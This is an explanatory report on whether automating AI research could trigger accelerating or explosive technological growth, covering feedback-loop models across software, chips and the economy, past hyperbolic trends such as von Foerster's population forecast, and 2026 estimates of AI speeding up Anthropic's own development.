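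The outcome depends on how quickly coordination improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than that but still outpaces rising difficulty, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

The outcome is sensitive to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Take the case with *r* = 1.5 again, but suppose this number grows only as *A*^*q*, and that the limit applies from the start. With *q* = 1, the singularity still comes in year 8. With *q* = 0.8, it comes in year 20. At *q* = 2/3, growth stays at 50% a year forever, and at lower values of *q* it slows down. Trammell believes researchers have usually been scarcer than the means to coordinate them, in which case past growth rates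 provide little evidence about *q*.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so many more of them could work together. Each one could also become more intelligent. Their biases are closely correlated at present, but developers could eventually make them think in more varied ways. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

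Trammell suggests testing the limits directly by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined research problem, such as making a small language model more efficient to train. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise it.

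## Can several technologies sustain an acceleration that none sustains alone?

The models so far mostly treat technology as a single quantity that feeds back on itself. But AI progress needs better algorithms, better chips and more factories, and an advance in one often helps the others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips run better chip-design tools. Better chips also let software researchers run more experiments. So a technology whose own feedback is too weak to keep it accelerating might keep accelerating with help from another.

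### Two strands that help each other

Suppose technology consists of software and chips. The table shows how much additional progress a small gain in either one causes over the next development cycle.

| | Further gain in software | Further gain in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 in software | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gain of 1 in chips | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Software and chips each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, so gains in either soon die out. When the two are linked, a gain of 1 in software leads to gains of 0.6 in software and 0.5 in chips, or 1.1 in total. In the next cycle, software gains (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.61 and chips gain (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60. The total is 1.21, and each later cycle multiplies it by 1.1.

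That factor of 1.1 is the reproduction number of the whole network. Once the proportions between the strands have settled, each cycle multiplies gains by this number, which mathematicians call the spectral radius of the table. If the cross-links are 0.3, the factor is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and gains fade.

| Cycle | One strand alone | Cross-links of 0.3 | Cross-links of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
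| 5 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.12 | 6.73 |

The links must run in both directions. For two strands that are each below 1, the network's reproduction number is above 1 only if the product of the cross-links is greater than the product of the two shortfalls from 1, here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Links of 0.5 each are enough, because their product is 0.25. If chips help software enormously but software does nothing for chips, the product is zero and gains still fade. The link between cars and early aeroplanes was mostly one-way, since aeroplane builders learned from car engines long before car makers had anything to learn from aeroplanes.

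Many weak links can have the same effect as a few strong ones. If every strand returns 0.6 of a gain to itself and 0.1 to each of the others, the total return is exactly 1 with five strands and 1.1 with six.

### When research organisations share improvements

Burtsev proves a theorem of this kind for research organisations, such as AI companies or national research programmes. Each entry in the table is now the boost that an improvement at one organisation gives to research at another, divided by how quickly research is getting harder at the second. If the network's reproduction number is above 1, small gains grow as they circulate, even if no organisation could amplify its gains alone.

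The theorem assumes that the gains are small, that their effects are proportional to their size and add together, and that the strengths of the links barely change while the gains spread. It also assumes that improvements reach other organisations without delay. The assumption of no delay matters least, because when all the effects are positive, delays change how fast gains grow or fade but not which of the two happens. The assumption of nearly constant link strengths matters more, because research gets harder as a paradigm runs out, so a network that amplifies gains today may stop doing so.

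Burtsev then simulates three invented networks. For each, he measures research effort relative to the single-developer case with moderate feedback (*a* = 3), which reached AGI in 12.9 years and superintelligence in 24.7.

| Network | Reproduction numbers of members | Sharing | Effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | One at 1, the others below | Weak | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 |
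| Open ecosystem | All below 1 | Strong | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Global competition | All below 1 | Uneven | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 |

In the simulation, the open ecosystem reaches superintelligence first despite putting in the least effort. But the networks differ in sharing, effort and delay, so the simulation can't show how much of that lead comes from sharing.

Rival companies often discover the same things, and a company gains nothing when another shares a method it already has. If most of what they share is duplication, they help each other less than the flow of papers and code suggests. Sharing helps most when organisations are good at different things.

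### Do successes in one field lead to successes in others?

Aletti, Crimaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Innovation Ecosystem Dynamics through Interacting Reinforced Bernoulli Processes*, looked for links between fields in about 5 million patents published from 1980 to 2013, sorted into eight broad categories such as chemistry and electricity. For each patent, they counted the citations it received within five years from later patents in each category. The patent was a success in a category if that count was more than 80% of the highest for any patent from the same year and original category.

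In their model, the chance that a category's next patent succeeds depends on earlier successes in all eight categories. To simplify the estimation, they assumed that every category affects every other equally. A past success has an estimated weight of about 0.30 in its own category and 0.055 in each of the other seven. Those seven weights add up to about 0.39, so more than half of a success's influence falls outside its own category.

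The weights add up to 0.69, the spectral radius of this network. In the model, the number of successes grows as the number of patents raised to the power of 0.69, so ten times as many patents bring only about five times as many successes.

This 0.69 is not evidence that technology falls short of the threshold for runaway progress. The model could not have produced amplification, because its rules cap the spectral radius at 1 to keep probabilities from exceeding 100%. It also measures time in patents instead of years, so if patenting sped up enough, successes would come faster every year even with a value of 0.69.

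The evidence for the links themselves is also weaker than it looks. It is mainly that successes grew at almost the same rate in all eight categories. A single shared rate explains 96.9% of the variation, compared with 97.2% for eight separate rates. But the definition of success could produce some of this similarity. The most-cited patent in each yearly group counts as a success however few citations it has, so every category collects successes every year regardless of what happens in the others. A better test would count patents as successes only if they reached a fixed number of citations.

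### Software, chip technology and chip production

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops in AI progress and considers separately what would happen once AI does all the work in each. The test is again whether doubling the inputs more than doubles the output (*r* above 1).

| Loop | What AI does | Estimate of *r* | Judged chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
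|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Develops better algorithms, training methods and synthetic data | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, using robots | Above 1 | about 80% |

The percentages are personal judgments from what Forethought calls a rough research note. The note does not account for regulation and other human obstacles, which would lower all three percentages.

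The software estimate draws on measurements of how fast algorithms improved in several fields. The values of *r* range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for automated problem solvers, with 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought also cites an overall estimate of 1.2 that allows for limited computing power, but with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

For chip technology, Forethought starts with a historical *r* of about 5 and multiplies it by 60%, its assumed share of human thinking in the cost of hardware research. It doubles the result to about 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI to be trained. It then cuts the figure to about 4 because the easiest improvements are running out, and lowers it again in deference to experts who think current chip designs are close to their physical limits. An error in any step would change the result, which may be why the judged chance is only 65% even though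 the estimate is so far above 1.

The argument for chip production relies less on data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots and factories, which makes *r* equal to 1. If the robots also improve at all, *r* rises above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower *r*, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

Even a loop that is likely to accelerate can be slow. Suppose *r* is 1.1 for chip production and the stock of robots and factories initially takes two years to double. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the one before, so the doubling time falls to one year after ten doublings, or about 15 years.

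According to Forethought, the *r* values of loops that operate together add up. The two-strand table shows why. The amount of research AI can do depends on the efficiency of its software multiplied by its computing power, so a 10% gain in either has the same effect. If *r* is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, a gain of 1 in either strand leads to gains of 0.7 in software and 0.5 in chips. The network's reproduction number is therefore 1.2, and the two loops accelerate together although neither would alone. The values add up this way only if AI does all the research in both fields and every computer benefits immediately from better chip designs.

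Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent and any one was enough, the figures would be 82.5% and 96.5%, even without counting cases where no single loop exceeds 1 but their sum does. Forethought's figures are lower because it expects the loops to succeed or fail together. For example, all three are weaker if extra intelligence is little use in research.

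### Adding the rest of the economy

Progress in AI also depends on money. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, therefore model a network of research sectors inside a whole economy. It has two kinds of feedback:

- In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive.
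- In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research, which raises output again.

Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. Economic output thus acts as another strand in the table, and it can push the network over the threshold when the research sectors alone would fall short.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explain that checking the condition requires knowing labour's share of the economy, the rate at which returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks AI performs in each sector. With their estimates, the long-run growth rate doubles if AI performs 8% of the tasks in every sector, and growth becomes explosive at 13%.

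Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in producing final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other sectors.

In the paper's best-known simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. That is much sooner than we would expect from the 13% threshold, since output can take many decades to reach infinity when feedback is only just strong enough. The difference probably comes from assuming that software research is fully automated, and the simulation doesn't show that AI will achieve this.

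The estimated returns to software research are another weak point because they may be too high. They draw on the study that estimated a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, and much of the Transformer's contribution appeared only as developers spent more on computing. If the calibration attributes that contribution to research, it overstates how much progress researchers would make with a fixed stock of computers.

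### What bottlenecks do to the 13% threshold

The low threshold also depends on how the model combines tasks. Davidson and colleagues use the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard choice in economics, which multiplies the contributions of different tasks together. Leaving aside machinery and other capital, if AI performs 13% of tasks and the amount of AI labour increases a million-fold, output rises by a factor of about 6 (1,000,000^0.13), and further increases in AI labour would keep raising it. If the tasks cannot replace one another at all, output can never exceed about 1.15 times (1/0.87) what people produce alone.

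Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), argue that such weak links restrain the growth explosion. As the number of AI workers grows, each further increase adds less to output, because people still perform the tasks that limit production. Davidson and colleagues call bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI but leave them out of their six-year simulation. They reply that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

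When doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, maximum output doubles every year only if the share of tasks done by people halves every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on. For growth to be explosive, that share must halve at ever shorter intervals, until AI does every task.

How fast AI can take over the remaining tasks is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between fields. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks determine how much it helps research in any field. Measurement has barely begun for networks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists as future work both splitting research into software, hardware and data, and estimating its condition for acceleration when economic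 feedback is included.

### Strands that need each other

Technologies can also be bottlenecks for one another. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, so software progress depends partly on the supply of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this dependence with the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. An elasticity of exactly 1 is the Cobb-Douglas case.

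The table shows how much research effort increases in an example where computing power and researchers start out equally important.

| Change in inputs | Complements (elasticity 0.5) | Cobb-Douglas (elasticity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the researchers, same computing power | 2.0 times | 32 times |
| 1,000 times the researchers, twice the computing power | 4.0 times | 45 times |
| 1,000 times both | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

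If computing power and researchers are complements, doubling the computing power adds as much in the second row as the first thousand-fold increase in researchers did. An explosion in software alone would then be very hard to sustain, because research effort would hit a ceiling while research kept getting harder. Faster chip production would raise the ceiling, but only as fast as people or robots could build chips and data centres. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that limits on training data could slow software progress in the same way.

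### Why construction lags behind ideas

A better algorithm can run on every computer in a company within days. Deploying a better chip takes longer because it needs production lines, and adding more chips requires buildings, power and cooling. These differences in speed matter most when no single technology can use its own gains to speed up its further progress.

In the two-strand example with cross-links of 0.5, suppose each new gain takes half a year to develop in software and three years in chips. The network's reproduction number is still 1.1, so gains still grow, but only by about 6% a year. If both strands took half a year, gains would grow by 21% a year, and if both took three years, by 3%. Speeding up software alone helps much less than speeding up both, because software's gains die out unless the slower strand renews them. Software could grow quickly without waiting for chips only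 if its own reproduction number were above 1, which is why the loop to which Forethought gives a 50% chance matters so much.

Even then, a company might not have enough computers to run what its researchers had designed. Burtsev models this limit separately. In his example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, after allowing for more efficient algorithms, and the available power grows by 28% a year. If the world has eight times the power AGI needs when the AGI software is ready, and feedback is moderate, the software for superintelligence takes another 12 years. By then there are enough computers to run it.

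With the strongest feedback, the software takes less than six months. Computing power must still grow another 12.5-fold, which takes ten years at 28% a year. Recent growth has been much faster. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that pace, the 12.5-fold growth would take about two years, still more than four times as long as the software.

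## Have past accelerating trends reached the singularities they pointed to?

Several accelerating trends have pointed to a singularity on a specific date. Some of those dates have passed, and none of the trends became infinite. The more useful questions are when each trend stopped following its curve and whether any feedback had been driving it.

### World population and 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Most animals compete harder as they get more crowded, so their growth slows down. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different, because they can communicate and form "coalitions" against the dangers of nature. A larger human population might therefore grow at a higher percentage rate. Their best fit was

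population = 179 billion / *τ*^0.99

where *τ* is the number of years left until mid-November 2026. The growth rate in this formula is 0.99/*τ* a year, and each doubling takes about half of the time that is left.

| Year | Population on the curve | Growth rate on the curve | Real population (UN estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 2.1% | 4.4 billion |
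| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 2.7% | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 3.8% | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 6.0% | 7.0 billion |
| 2024 | 76 billion | 42% | 8.2 billion |

The actual population growth rate peaked soon after the paper appeared. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts the peak at 2.1% in 1968, while IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* gives 2.3% in 1963. Both figures are higher than the curve's growth rate at the time, so population was at first ahead of the forecast. As late as 1987, *Science* published a piece by Stuart Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell behind only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The forecast looked accurate for about 25 years after growth had stopped accelerating.

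Those years of accuracy are weak evidence for the formula, because ordinary exponential growth also comes close to the real population. Starting from 3.0 billion people in 1960, growth of 1.8–2% a year gives 5.4–5.8 billion in 1993. The formula gives about 5.6 billion, which is also close to the real number.

The end date was also less certain than the margin of 5.5 years either way that von Foerster and colleagues gave. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used their method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the blog post *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with an end date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. The original formula implies that the population was one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

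Demographers therefore learned little from the passing of the date. Even with the end date at the far end of the margin, in 2032, the formula gives about 23 billion people in 2024. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) says the forecast assumed exponential growth, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. The forecast instead assumed that the growth rate itself would keep rising, and that assumption failed.

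Von Foerster and colleagues did not think it had to. They wanted people to control population deliberately, and calculated that this would take a cut of about half in the birth rate. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, though longer lives have helped to keep the total growing. (How seriously they meant the date is another matter. It was von Foerster's birthday, and MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that he had trained as a magician and never broke character.)

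### Warships in the 1860s

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* describes a much less famous singularity. From 1637 onwards, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships roughly followed

tonnage = constant / (1869 − year)^(1/3)

On this curve, doubling the size of a ship takes seven-eighths of the time left before the singularity. The *Royal Sovereign* of 1701 measured 1,883 tons, so a ship twice as large should have appeared around 1848. The *Duke of Wellington*, at 3,759 tons, appeared in 1852.

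The same records contain eleven jumps of more than ten years when measured against a straight line followed by an exponential, but none when measured against the hyperbola. That lack of jumps is less impressive than it sounds, because a ship can't be further ahead of the hyperbola than the time left before the curve reaches infinity. The *Warrior* of 1860, one of the first armoured warships with an iron hull, was nearly 50% larger than the previous record holder. This was a jump of 77 years against the exponential but only nine against the hyperbola, and nine years was almost all the time left before the hyperbola reached infinity.

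The navy's data stop soon after the end date, so the best evidence of what happened next comes from a civilian ship, the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858. It failed commercially. Its first voyage to America brought in $120,000, far less than the $700,000 its owners had expected. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899. Grace wonders whether the forces behind the trend drove shipbuilders to keep following it until they reached some limit.

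AI Impacts doesn't know why ship sizes would follow a hyperbola. Navies wanted large ships because they carried more guns and were harder to sink, but that explains steady growth as well as acceleration. Building a large ship did not make the next one easier to build. The simpler explanation is that wooden ships grew slowly until steam and iron allowed a burst of faster growth. The singularity would then appear only because one smooth curve was fitted to two different periods.

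### Economic history as a series of growth modes

Something similar could be true of the world economy. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of economic output as a combination of three exponential growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. In this model, the growth rate is steady within each mode and rises only when a new mode takes over, so it made two large jumps, when farming began and when industry began.

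Each mode grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before it and multiplied world output by a few hundred. Hanson estimates in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that output has so far doubled about every 15 years under industry, some 60 times as fast as under farming, which implies a doubling about every 900 years under farming. Hanson's model suggests that the transition to industry is still incomplete and that the doubling time is falling toward about six years, which would make growth 150 times as fast as under farming.

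In the fitted model, the industrial revolution was a smoother transition than the shift from hunting to farming. Farming was a substitute for hunting, but industry and farming complemented each other, so industrial output could raise total output only gradually while farming remained important.

If a third transition made growth another hundred times as fast, a doubling time of six years would fall to about three weeks. Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode could begin within a century. Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* restates the forecast as a change, completed within five years, to an economy that doubles every month or faster. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes the conclusion, which depends on growth coming in modes and on the next transition resembling the earlier ones.

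Two transitions are very little evidence for predicting a third. Even if every speed-up came from the same probability distribution, the chance that a third would fall between the first two in size is only one in three. The timing is also uncertain. By Roodman's figures, world output rose 99-fold between 1820 and 2019, and its last doubling took 19 years. At this pace, the industrial growth mode would end around 2038 if a mode ends after multiplying output 200-fold, or around 2063 if it ends after 500-fold. Starting the count before 1820 would make both dates earlier.

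A new growth mode would be a dramatic change, but growth would still be exponential. A singularity would require infinitely many modes within a finite time, and Hanson predicts only one more.

### Roodman's random model of world output

Roodman instead looks for a single process behind the whole history. The data run from 10,000 BCE, when output was about $1.6 billion (in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. A simple curve fits them very well. Like von Foerster's, it makes output inversely proportional to a power of the time left before the curve reaches infinity, but the power is 1.79 instead of 0.99 and the end date is 2047. (The power is calculated from the values Roodman gives for the curve.) On this curve, each doubling of output raises its growth rate by about 47%.

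The full model adds chance through the jump-diffusion equation's small continuous shocks. It also has drift, which rises with output, but no breakthroughs. A plague or a run of good harvests can shift the path for centuries. In one of 20 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others this hasn't happened by 5000 CE. The median date for output becoming infinite is 1527 CE.

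Starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite in Roodman's model is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model's chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹, which measures only how strongly its assumptions lead to infinity. Roodman's margins allow for random events and errors in estimating the model's parameters, but not for the model having the wrong form.

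There is good evidence that the industrial revolution was a break with earlier growth, as in Hanson's account, rather than a lucky run of small shocks. Roodman repeatedly fitted his growth model to the data before a given date and checked where the next observation fell among the model's predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time. If the model were right, the chance of this for any three given dates would be one in a thousand.

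Since 1990 the error has gone the other way, with four observations in a row lower than predicted. The simple curve implies growth of more than 6% a year by 2019, but output that takes 19 years to double grows by less than 4% a year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend. Roodman wrote *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) partly to challenge the ordinary expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population stops growing and poor countries catch up, but that expectation has so far been more accurate.

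Roodman gives an example of the feedback that might explain the long-run trend. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the number of units of output just produced. Each input therefore grows from 1 to 2 in the first generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Next, each input grows from 2 to 6, which multiplies output by 9, to 36. In the third generation, each input grows to 42, and output reaches 1,764.

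Growth in this example gets faster every generation, but the delay between rounds of investment keeps output finite. Like Sandberg, Roodman regards infinite output as a sign that the model is being applied outside the range where it works. In another version, the economy uses up natural resources, and the explosion turns into a collapse. Roodman concludes only that long-run growth is unstable and could explode or collapse, and that AI is the most likely route to another explosion.

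### How good are the ancient data?

Nobody measured world output in 10,000 BCE, so Roodman calculated the first figure by multiplying a population of 4 million by $400 per person per year, an estimate of what people need to survive. The second figure is for 5,000 years later. In the technical paper, Roodman (2020) admits that calling such output "observed" stretches the truth. Until about 1800, output is mostly population multiplied by a near-subsistence income, so for most of history the output curve is not independent of the population curve.

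Errors in these estimates easily change the growth rates. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, world output took about a thousand years to double after year 0. If output in year 0 was twice the estimate, it didn't grow over that millennium, and if it was half the estimate, it quadrupled. Overcoming Bias calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor", which is as much a problem for Hanson's modes as for a smooth curve.

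A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objects that if a model is just a curve plus an unexplained error, any curve will fit, even the Manhattan skyline. Roodman's model avoids this problem by stating how shocks arise and carry forward, which is why it could fail its own test. But the commenter also thinks the data are so bad that we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from an informal debate.

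### Milestones that come ever closer together

Other writers count turning points instead of measuring output. The futurist Ray Kurzweil combined 15 lists of major events, from the origin of life to the computer, and showed that the gaps between the events shrink towards the present. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov found that each gap in a list of evolutionary and historical crises was about 2.67 times shorter than the previous one, which put the end of the series around 2004.

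The calculation is a geometric series. If the last gap was *d* years and each gap is a fraction *q* of the one before, the remaining gaps add up to

*d* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

With Panov's ratio, *q* is 0.375, so infinitely many further events must fit into a period 60% as long as the last gap. With any such ratio, the singularity therefore falls soon after the list's last entry.

World output did not reach the singularity that its doubling times pointed to. *Hyperbolic growth* gives the doubling times from year 0 to 1975 as 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. On average, each was 55% of the one before. If that ratio had held after 1975, all later doublings would have fitted into 15 × 0.55/0.45, or about 18 years, putting the singularity in 1993. Instead, the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

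Doublings of output can be compared across centuries, but milestones have no fixed unit, and people remember recent events in finer detail. Suppose a historian in 2000 picks the main events of 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, halving the distance each time. The gaps between events also halve, and the series converges on 2000. A historian who used the same rule in 1900 would get a series that converges on 1900. Neither pattern would be evidence of how fast change was happening.

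If the apparent acceleration comes from how people remember history, the projected singularity should fall close to the time the list was made. The known dates fit this. In 2018, Andrey Korotayev reanalysed lists from around 2000 and got 2027 from Panov's events and 2029 from those Kurzweil used. A real singularity that happened to be near would produce similar dates, so a fair test needs lists made in 1800 or 1900.

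Kurzweil answers that 15 lists from different sources show the same trend. Pooling them reduces the influence of any one author's taste, but it can't remove a bias that all the authors share, and they all looked back from roughly the same point in history.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected many of these lists, also objects to the extrapolation. He combined them into 28 milestones and found that an S-curve fit the growth of complexity as well as an exponential did. On his S-curve, change was fastest around the end of the twentieth century, and later milestones should come further apart. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. An S-curve is only 10% below the exponential it began as when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half.

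But Modis's measure still depends on which events people chose to list. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that importance equals the change in complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone. A short gap between milestones therefore automatically counts as a large change in complexity.

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but argues that a new one takes over as each levels off, so overall progress keeps accelerating. This has happened repeatedly in computing, but it isn't guaranteed. No airliner as fast as Concorde has replaced it on transatlantic routes. Korotayev's view is closer to Modis's, because he interprets the date the trend points to as the point where acceleration gives way to slower growth.

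### Feedback that weakened, or never existed

Researchers can't tell from a close fit whether feedback was ever present, because growth modes, changes of material and selective memory can all produce curves like these. They would have better evidence if they could measure the causes separately from the curve. If the feedback was real, they should also be able to find which cause changed when the trend broke.

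Population comes closest to passing this test. Roodman explains that for most of history, better farming led to more people, as in Kremer's model. In the last century or so, women in most of the world have had fewer children as living standards rose, so economic growth no longer produced more people as it once had, and population growth slowed. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) interprets this as a real loop between people and technology that weakened when population growth did. The fit alone could not have shown that the loop was real, because so much of the early data is guesswork.

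Nobody has found a comparable feedback loop for warships, and the lists of milestones can be explained without one. World output is harder to judge. Rich societies do pay for more research, so part of the loop still operates, but the jump in the nineteenth century and the slowdown since 1990 are both evidence against a single constant feedback over twelve thousand years.

Alexander suggests that AI could repair the broken loop by turning money into researchers without waiting for people to be born and educated. If it does, the change should appear first in the rate of research, just as population growth slowed decades before the total population fell behind the curve.

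## Is AI research already a self-sustaining loop?

If AI is restoring the loop between growth and research, AI research is the natural place to look for faster progress. At one company, Anthropic, progress has probably sped up, and AI is probably the main reason. But in a self-sustaining loop, progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding staff and computers. The most direct estimate so far is that AI research has not reached that point.

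### How much of the work AI does

Most of the figures come from the AI companies. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI has automated it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of work AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that outsiders can't check this figure because Anthropic published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings.

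This share is also hard to convert into speed. If people did the other 74% of the work unaided, and no task could replace another, research capacity would be at most 1.35 times (1/0.74) what people could manage alone. In practice AI also helps with the other tasks, so the gain could be larger.

OpenAI announced in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that it had reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the 4–8 hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

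Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, and AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May. In a July note, METR (2026) estimates the effect on research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard formula implies that output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old and doesn't take more lines to do the same work.

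People's own estimates are less reliable. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of its earlier trial, in which developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In an update on that trial, METR (2026) says AI probably speeds developers up now. But its newer data are weak, partly because cutting participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed who took part.

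Independent tests on real research are rare. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions before them rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. But the cases do show why completed experiments are a poor measure of whether the research is done.

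### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes a report by METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI but is very uncertain about that share. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

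The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR also warns that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

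Outsiders can't check much of this either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

As of September, Anthropic judged that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But the two positions are closer than they sound, because if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8, and METR's margin of error is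 much wider than the gap between 1.8 and 2.

Part of the disagreement is about how much a company's overall progress speeds up when its staff become more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making staff work five times as fast would be enough.

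By October, staff told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If progress rises with a fixed power of staff productivity, a 12-fold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 on Anthropic's estimate and 2.9 on Redwood's. The measured doubling lies between the two, but this is only loosely reassuring because METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

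### How strong would the loop have to be?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other researchers try to estimate three numbers: the return to research, the response of AI capability to better algorithms, and the response of research effort to better AI. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the product of these numbers is above 1.

The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The second number comes from the relationship between computing power and Epoch AI's index, which implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third number is almost unknown, so the paper works out how large it would need to be.

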